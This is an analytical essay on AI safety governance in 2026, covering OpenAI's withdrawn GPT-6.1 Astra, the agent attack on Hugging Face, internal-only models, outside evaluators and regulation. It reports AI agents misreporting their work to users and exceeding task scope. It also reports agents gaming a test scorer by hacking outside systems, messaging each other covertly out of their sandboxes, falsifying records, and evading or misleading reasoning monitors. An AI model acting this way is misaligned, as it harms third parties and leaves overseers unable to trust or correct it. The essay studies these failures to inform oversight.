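On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), but it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas of the company's alignment tests.

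One area was deception. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. The other was what OpenAI calls scope authorization. The model continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The two faults are worse together, because a user can't correct an unauthorised step the model doesn't report.

OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety, told the press in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). None of the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns honesty or staying within a task, so an outsider can't tell from the policy what the bar was or how far short of it the model fell.

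Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reports that Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task gets difficult. A model that stops to ask at every obstacle is little use to someone who wants a long job finished. But training that rewards finishing can also teach a model to push past limits, and GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent.

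Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had done well in OpenAI's own tests, receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than older models did. GPT-6 Astra had passed OpenAI's tests despite having a similar fault, which is a reason to trust a failing result on those tests more than a passing one.

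News reports differ on what OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont wrote that it was "delaying" the release and Zeff that it was "scrapping" it. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, and CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, both reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release it. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because OpenAI dropped this version but kept its base model, which is the model as it exists before the later training that shapes its behaviour. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, explains that OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

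### What scientists made of the decision

Independent scientists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought talk of slowing down addressed the wrong issue, and wanted governments to write enforceable rules.

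Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also wanted independent oversight. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the cause in place, and asked for evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests.

Jackson credits OpenAI with making a costly choice. It came the day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He expected cynics to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but noted that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. He objects to a private company making the decision at all, because a competitor with the same test results might have gone ahead with a release.

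OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement, so it evidently thought a later version was good enough. The release doesn't show whether the company had removed the cause of the deception and overreach or had only improved the model's scores, the distinction Barez drew. If OpenAI kept to its plan for the base model, "delayed" was also a fair description.

### An attack that began inside a test

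Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra kept it away from customers' files and accounts, but did not limit what such a model might do during training, testing or use by OpenAI's own staff. A serious incident of this kind had already occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release.

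OpenAI was running the ExploitGym cyber test on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model, which was of similar size. Many copies ran at once as agents, able to act on a computer by themselves. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave messages for one another through a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

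| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | One left a first message for others, during training | No reported response |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Security staff opened an incident, then rebuilt the service |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board | OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests |
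| 11–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on these tests |
| 16 July | Were attacking OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An OpenAI security alert started an investigation |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible |

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and METR found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they expected the scoring program to reject any answer not obtained in the intended way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scoring program did not check how they had obtained their answers, so the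 agents could have stopped days earlier with the same result.

That motive is less sinister than a plan to escape human control, but it isn't very reassuring. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Impossible tasks and a strong tendency to keep trying were enough to lead them to it. Some agents refused to take part. Others wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One stopped because it doubted it had permission, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead.

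METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at the week of the attack, and had to rely on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records. The agents under investigation had also researched how to falsify those records, and METR found small false entries in about 7% of those it evaluated. OpenAI is the only source for what happened during the earlier training and to its systems afterwards. Still, METR's main findings rest on the agents' own messages. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot.

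### Why the internal version was less safe

OpenAI had weaker protections on the models it was testing than on those it sold, partly by design, as in other capability tests. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Testing for dangerous capabilities can therefore create some of the danger being measured, so models need stronger containment during testing than in customer use.

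OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning. They covered many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

The human failure seems at least as important. In late May, a team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what that activity meant. Rebuilding the service wiped the message board, and the tests started again. Better monitors alone would not have fixed this, since a team had already seen the activity.

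### Reviews and pauses before release

If a model can cause harm before release, a company also has to decide when it is safe to run. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was an early attempt to decide this, and a longer review might have caught more of the bad behaviour it missed. But the July attack suggests that reviewing a finished model can also be too late, because the first unauthorised message at OpenAI appeared during training, about two months before the break-in.

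OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. Astra-class models must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. The company also monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

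These rules depend on monitors that stronger models may be able to evade. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got sabotage past them too. This doesn't show that the model tends to evade monitors when it hasn't been told to, and OpenAI found that it broke security rules less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. The result is still concerning because OpenAI is relying more on such monitors.

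OpenAI has also paused training at times. After the July attack, it paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. After disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation, it again paused training of its most advanced models in the week before it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra. Kobie's list of that summer's incidents also includes one involving an Australian health statistics site and the leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

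The second pause suggests that OpenAI restarted in August without knowing how large the problem was. It doesn't prove that the first round of repairs failed, because a company can discover old incidents late. The pauses still delayed the company's most valuable work, and a test at release would have come too late to have the same effect.

OpenAI's written framework had provided little basis for any of this. It requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", once a model reaches the Critical level. Astra was the first model rated Critical, so the rule did not cover the less capable model that led the July attack.

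### Safety cases for training

On the day it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines that would extend this kind of control to every large training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. It treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

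*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how the process would work. The team in charge of a training run writes an argument that the run is safe, which must cover the training that discourages misbehaviour, the sandboxes that contain it and the monitoring that detects it. A colleague then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the team must reply.

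Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety, and a head or vice-president of research, review both sides, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. If someone finds a new problem that undermines the argument, such as a security flaw, a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect. Leaders' performance reviews take account of how they handle these duties. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings and tell any affected outsiders as soon as possible.

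The individual veto in the guidelines is a real change, because whoever wants to continue a run has to persuade every reviewer. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of its safety group. But all the reviewers work for the company and have an interest in its next model. It is also still hard to judge a run before anyone knows what the model will learn.

A dissenting report is useful only if its author feels free to argue that a run should stop. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that the three had broken rules on sensitive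 information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but the dismissals could have the same effect on other staff either way.

On 18 November, the day after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage of a model's life. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and for release to customers, it adds protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment. Internal use therefore has its own requirements and is no longer just a step towards release.

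### The model Anthropic kept for itself

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described two unreleased models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic planned to use it only inside the company.

Model 2's lead depends on the measure. Mowshowitz notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general scale of ability, which he equates to about a month of progress. If scores on that scale are comparable over time, Anthropic was selling slightly stronger models by September. Model 2's lead was larger on a test of how well models can stand in for the company's researchers, whose work helps Anthropic build its next model. It scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

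Mowshowitz can think of several good reasons for not releasing the model, including that Anthropic may have specialised it for internal work, thought it too dangerous, or wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. The reason matters a great deal to outsiders because a specialised tool raises few new questions, while a model too dangerous to sell might also be too dangerous to give to a large research staff.

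Anthropic disclosed that the model existed and included it in its assessment of misalignment risk, which is more than the public usually learns about an unreleased model. But the report covered events only up to 15 July, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review.

The same report describes a case in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz also points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic did not notice until the events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. He therefore doubts Anthropic's argument that monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour.

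### The dispute over internal-only models

By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep all future frontier models internal. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debate. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult to contain or control in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the monitors.

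Some of the people Mills spoke to thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option was to keep the models inside the companies and sell products based on them, for example in science and mathematics. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said secrecy was not a solution: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility began in training and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed an early stage of training for one recent model to improve security.

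Mills's sources are anonymous, so it is hard to know how widely employees share these views, but the July attack and the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra make the concerns credible. Anthropic's reply also seems right but incomplete. Internal-only use is a good defence against criminals who would misuse a model as customers, but it offers little protection from a model that its own developers can't control, which was the employees' main complaint. Anthropic should therefore explain more fully to the public how it controls Model 2.

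### Power and secrecy

An internal-only model also gives its owner abilities that nobody else has. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. A published proof benefits everyone, but the company can use a model's skill at finding software flaws or speeding up AI research without telling anyone. If the internal model helps to build its successor, the company's lead could grow while its public products barely change.

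Releasing a model reduces that advantage because customers, competitors and defenders can use it too. It does so only partly, since Anthropic and OpenAI already reserve their models' strongest cyber and biology abilities for chosen users. Companies also need sales to pay for training, so they are unlikely to keep every strong model to themselves for long. The concern is most serious for models that mainly do AI research, since these could be worth more to a company used internally than sold.

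Secrecy is the more immediate problem. When a company sells a model, thousands of people can find faults in it, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Far fewer people can find faults in an internal model, and most of them are employees. Fewer rules also apply to internal models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models released outside the company and covers internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

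According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face caught the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and published a warning in July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later. In the Australian case, Jackson writes, OpenAI seemingly didn't tell officials for weeks. A company that discovers a problem with an unreleased model can often choose when others hear about it, and a victim with weaker security than Hugging Face might never find out by itself.

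The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that OpenAI's nonprofit must account for how the company handled the incident, even though no customer had ever used the model. OpenAI's staff decided how to test a model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it, what to do when agents began working together, and how soon to restart after a partial repair. The nonprofit kept full control over safety and security decisions when OpenAI restructured, and state attorneys general secured commitments about those decisions.

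## Outside evaluators and governments

Some of the most useful criticism of company test results has come from outside evaluators, chiefly METR and two government bodies, AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States. They lose no sales if a model does badly, and they bring methods that a company's red team may not have tried. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders can find dangerous abilities that a company missed and show that it overestimated others.

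Anyone can test a model once it is on sale. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, publishes results for 78 models. In its tests, a single jailbreak attempt got help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time, compared with 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. The companies' own system cards rarely allow such comparisons. But attackers can try repeatedly, so even low rates are not very reassuring. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% chance each time would succeed at least once in 50 attempts about half the time. Success also depends heavily on skill. In one of Gray Swan's public competitions, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model's safeguards, but together they did so more than 157,000 times.

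Outside evaluators need the company's cooperation to help with the decision to release a model. Tests of the public product come too late to affect that decision, and they can't show what the model would do without its safeguards.

### What testers need and what they get

Charnock and colleagues divide that cooperation into access to the model, information about it, and time. **Black-box access** only lets testers send requests and read replies. **Grey-box access** also shows them some of the model's internal workings or lets them train it further. **White-box access** exposes all its internal activity. For example, a tester who can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word can often estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear.

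In January 2026 they proposed three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Requests and replies, including the written reasoning; earlier snapshots and a helpful-only model; classifiers on or off | Dangerous topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, details of its safeguards, and the company's word on its own results | At least 20 business days |
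| AL2 | Further training, word probabilities and the classifiers' responses | A detailed description of how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All internal activity, full control over further training, and direct access to the classifiers | Full internal reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, AISI and another tester, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is usually long enough to use existing tests to find obvious faults in a model, but not to design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong.

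Companies have sometimes shared more information. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with details of their design and known weaknesses, which is roughly AL2. METR got much less for one of its 2025 evaluations, only an assurance from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. In 2026 METR read unpublished material behind one of Anthropic's risk reports. Its investigators also read internal records at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, but had only six days there.

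In the published cases, companies seem to have been more willing to share confidential information with evaluators than to give them more time to test. This doesn't help evaluators much, because people with a week to test a model can't make much use of extra documents. But Charnock and colleagues worked from public sources, so some evaluators may have had better access than anyone has reported.

Companies have reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. A tester could leak a way around the safeguards, and one who works for several companies could accidentally pass knowledge between them. Supervising testers also takes staff time. A model may change so much during a four-week test that the results no longer apply to the version on sale. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is already feasible if the model stays on the company's servers and testers use accounts that expire. When they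 wrote, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

### Agreement and disagreement

METR disputed the reasoning behind Anthropic's risk rating for Opus 4.6, and could check that reasoning more closely because it had seen some of the unpublished evidence. Later that year, it largely agreed with Anthropic about Mythos 5.1's research abilities.

AISI and OpenAI got different results for GPT-6 Astra because AISI simulated cyberattacks and OpenAI simulated ordinary coding work. Both results could be right, but anyone who saw only OpenAI's would have missed the model's tendency to attack out-of-bounds targets.

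The public sometimes learns of an outside evaluator's findings only through the company that made the model, as when Anthropic reported CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards. Such a report is weaker evidence than one from CAISI itself, because a company can choose which findings to share.

In all these cases the company could accept or ignore the evaluators' findings, and only a government can force a company to act on them.

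### The American framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on powerful AI models, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified set of cyber tests and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

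The shorter period is just long enough for the 20 business days in the European code. But the order covers only cyber ability. It would cover a model that could help design a biological weapon, or one that deceived its users as GPT-6.1 Astra did, only if the model was also good at breaking into computers. The order gives CAISI no named role, although CAISI already tests models for the government. The Commerce Department is only one of several bodies that the lead agencies must consult.

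The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used separate export powers to force the suspension of Fable 5. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI then previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request, instead of launching it openly. OpenAI told the government who the partners were, and the administration approved a broad launch by 8 July.

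No published rule required OpenAI to wait for that approval, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor, so its decision to wait was not entirely voluntary. Companies also had no way of knowing what would satisfy the government. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, said that nobody knew the requirements, apparently including the administration.

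The framework might have answered that complaint, but the White House finalised it in August and kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported the same in mid-October. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does stop them, AISI could lose early access to American models, and the companies would lose one of their best outside testers.

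In connection with the order, Anthropic has made its own promise to give the government early access to any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards. It has also promised to assign technical staff to work with the government's testers and to provide computing power for their research. This should make the tests better, but testers who rely on a company's staff and computers are less independent of it.

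### California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act mostly concerns what companies publish. It requires OpenAI to explain publicly how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to do so. OpenAI must also publish a report on each model the law covers and tell the authorities about critical safety incidents. The law doesn't set a maximum level of risk or require a state official to approve a release.

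The framework covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the one in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework.

The European rules address the risk itself more directly. OpenAI's framework for meeting them says it won't release a model unless the remaining risk is acceptable, and that it must record why it thinks so and what could make that reasoning fail. OpenAI reconsiders its report on its most capable models every six months, but can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. It still decides what "acceptable" means, and says only that it "may" ask independent evaluators for help.

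Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to check such judgements. It can run its own evaluation of a general-purpose model, restrict the model's sale in the EU, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the investigations could clarify how far the Commission's powers extend.

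| Rule | What a company publishes or reports | Who judges the risk | Power to stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's transparency law | Its framework, a report on each model and serious incidents | The company | None in advance |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Much the same, with regular updates | The company, then the Commission if it investigates | The Commission can restrict a model |
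| US order of 2 June | Nothing to the public | The National Security Agency, for cyber ability only | None under the order |
| US export controls | Nothing to the public | The Commerce Department | Used against Fable 5 in June |

The rules on publishing a process are now fairly detailed, but the rules on the level of risk are vague or depend on an official's discretion. A company could describe a weak process accurately and still comply with California's law. Publication still has some value, because a company that breaks a promise it had to publish is easier to hold to account.

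### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them, and the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni is partly about this kind of contact. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October and added that some of the information they allegedly shared might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

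Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

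OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, it called this a breach of trust but did not say what they had shared.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a rule about sensitive information while giving an investigator something useful, and companies need such rules. But OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the breach and chose the penalty, and it was also the company METR had been investigating.

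After the dismissals, employees who aren't sure what the rules allow will probably tell evaluators less, and the evaluators may never learn what they missed. A written agreement on what staff can share would help, and so would a named liaison, which Charnock and colleagues recommend for other reasons. In their letter, the three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

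### Whether someone else should approve releases

The main argument for independent approval is that AI companies profit from a release while others bear much of the risk. In California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says AI companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily". A common rule would also keep careful companies from losing customers to rivals that release similar models without waiting. Anthropic supports such a rule in principle. On the day the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, the company called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

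Approval before release would do little about harm from models used inside a company, however. Mackenzie Arnold, managing director for US law and policy at the legal research group LawAI, wants mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more insight into internal deployments. These would have been more useful in the Hugging Face case than a release licence, since OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved.

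Delay is the most obvious drawback of a government review. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a 30-day review would have taken up 40% of the time between them, and a 90-day review would have lasted longer than the whole gap. A government could shorten the delay by running its tests alongside the company's own, but defenders would still wait longer for better tools.

The shortage of experts is harder to fix. The Tech Force, a federal programme launched in December 2025 to recruit technical staff for cybersecurity, had hired only 10 people by late May, according to Defense One (2026). PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had not hired the experts it needed and was left with an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. Other countries have similar gaps. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*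 (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found most of them better prepared in institutions than in technical evaluation or in checking compliance. An agency that can't run good tests would either approve whatever the company's own results supported or block models without good evidence.

Secrecy makes this worse because outsiders cannot tell which of the two is happening. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but warns that a president could use an unpublished process to punish a critic or favour a political ally. Secrecy also helps large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out when the White House previewed the framework, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework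 published.

These are good objections to the American system of 2026, but a better law could address some of them. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the test questions classified while publishing a threshold, so that developers at least know whether they face a review. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court.

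No American approval process would cover every model. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House framework does not restrict open models after their release, and Chinese developers have little reason to seek the US government's goodwill. A strict review could therefore delay the companies that cooperate while similar models spread from elsewhere. This is a reason to review only the most capable models, where American companies are still some months ahead.

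## Competing rules for deciding when the evidence runs out

A company that can't tell whether a model is safe still has to choose between releasing it and waiting. Companies, researchers and critics have proposed several rules for making that choice. They disagree mainly about whether it is worse to release a dangerous model or to hold back a safe one, and about how much a company should consider what its rivals are doing.

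An invented example shows why better tests may not settle the matter. Suppose that releasing a model early is worth $1 million and might cause $1 billion of harm. If the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100,000 and release looks worthwhile. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 million and the company should wait. The expected loss equals the benefit at 1 in 1,000. If evaluators can only place the chance somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, their estimate gives the company almost no help in deciding.

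The sum also puts lost sales and harms in the same dollar terms, although a company can earn back lost sales and some harms are irreversible. It subtracts other people's losses from the company's gains as if the same person had both. Insurance wouldn't fix this. It is a form of risk transfer, which Ziosi and colleagues exclude from their review of safety practices because it doesn't reduce the harm itself.

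The sum also leaves out what the company could learn by waiting. Suppose evaluators think the two chances are equally likely. The average is then about 1 in 200 and the expected loss is about $5 million, so the company should wait. But a perfect test would reveal the lower chance half the time, and releasing the model would then be worth $900,000 after subtracting the expected harm. The test is worth up to $450,000 on average, so the company should run it if the testing and the delay cost less than that. If no such test exists, waiting still avoids the harm but doesn't help the company decide.

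| Rule | Who has used or proposed it | What the company does when tests are unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release unless the model crosses a threshold | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Releases it, perhaps after more tests |
| Treat the model as dangerous until tests rule that out | Anthropic for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI for Astra | Adds safeguards as if the model were dangerous |
| Count only the risk added to what other models allow | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in some cases | Compares it with models already available |
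| Release in stages | Anthropic and OpenAI | Starts with a few users and watches what happens |
| Give defenders access first | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Lets vetted defenders use it to make repairs |
| Require a safety case | Google DeepMind | Waits until it has a convincing argument for safety |
| Stop until people understand the risks | Some critics, and OpenAI in the form of shared limits | Waits, alone or together with its rivals |

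Companies often combine these rules. Anthropic, for example, has used thresholds, staged release and early access for defenders in the same year.

### Thresholds and the burden of proof

The case for releasing a model unless it crosses a threshold is that the company commits itself before it knows how much money is at stake. Ziosi and colleagues describe the same order in ordinary risk management, where an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before comparing its results with them. In AI, crossing a threshold usually means adding safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the three policies it compared also set conditions for halting development and release if the safeguards were not good enough.

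A threshold can only catch a danger that someone has described and can measure. No threshold led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview or OpenAI to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra. Testers also miss abilities that customers later find. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of that policy, argues that "no small team" can bring out everything internet users will, so companies should allow for this when they set thresholds.

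Google DeepMind's lower alert thresholds partly answer this objection, and a company can still hold back a model that has crossed no threshold. But competition makes holding back commercially costly. It also gives a company a reason to conclude that its model is still below the threshold, since a rival with the same results might conclude the same.

Treating a model as dangerous until tests rule that out shifts the burden of proof. Developments Today's *OpenAI frames AGI as a political and economic question* reports a similar view from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that deployment can require erring on the side of caution and relaxing constraints only when more evidence supports it. The argument relies on a mistaken release doing far more harm than a needless delay. In the invented example, the delay loses $1 million, while the release could do a thousand times as much damage.

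Failing to find a danger never fully rules it out, and a company can rule out fewer dangers as models pass more tests. Eventually every new model counts as dangerous under the rule, which then no longer helps the company tell them apart. Anthropic ran into this problem with its biology tests.

In practice the rule has been milder than it sounds. Anthropic still released Opus 4 and OpenAI still released Astra, each with stronger protections. A false alarm then means that some honest users have requests blocked, which the company can later allow. That seems reasonable, but if rivals don't block the same requests, the cautious company will lose some of the biologists and programmers who use its model.

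### Comparing a model with what is already available

**Marginal risk** is the extra danger a release creates beyond what people can already do with other models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both allow themselves to consider it, and Reflection designed its biology trial around it by comparing its model with Kimi K3. If attackers can already use an equally capable model, withholding a new one gives up its benefits and prevents almost no harm. Anthropic made a similar argument in defending Fable 5, pointing out that much weaker models could do what the reported jailbreak had unlocked.

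The argument is correct for one company whose rivals have already acted, but it fails when several companies decide at once. Suppose two companies in the invented example have equally dangerous models, and putting either on sale creates a 1 in 100 chance of the $1 billion harm. Once one is on sale, the other adds almost no risk. Each company expects the other to release, counts its own added risk as close to zero, and releases. Together they gain $2 million and create an expected loss of about $10 million, so it would have been much better if both had waited, even though each applied the rule correctly.

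The comparison also works better for misuse than for misalignment. A criminal needs only one capable model, so a second may add little risk. But if models attack systems on their own, a second one adds to the damage done by the first.

Companies have tried to limit what this reasoning can justify. They set fixed baselines in their thresholds, and Anthropic requires extra approvals when its case rests heavily on rivals' risks. Those approvals make the argument harder to use casually, but they don't help when two companies are each waiting to see what the other will do.

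### Learning from a staged release

Staged release replaces one large decision with several smaller ones. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* takes its title from Altman's description of how OpenAI plans to proceed. OpenAI recommends a similar approach to governments in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls for agreeing on safeguards now, learning from experience and strengthening the rules as models improve, so that the perfect does not become "the enemy of good".

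The best argument for this approach is that users find things testers miss, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. A company that runs the model on its own computers can then tighten the safeguards before admitting more users.

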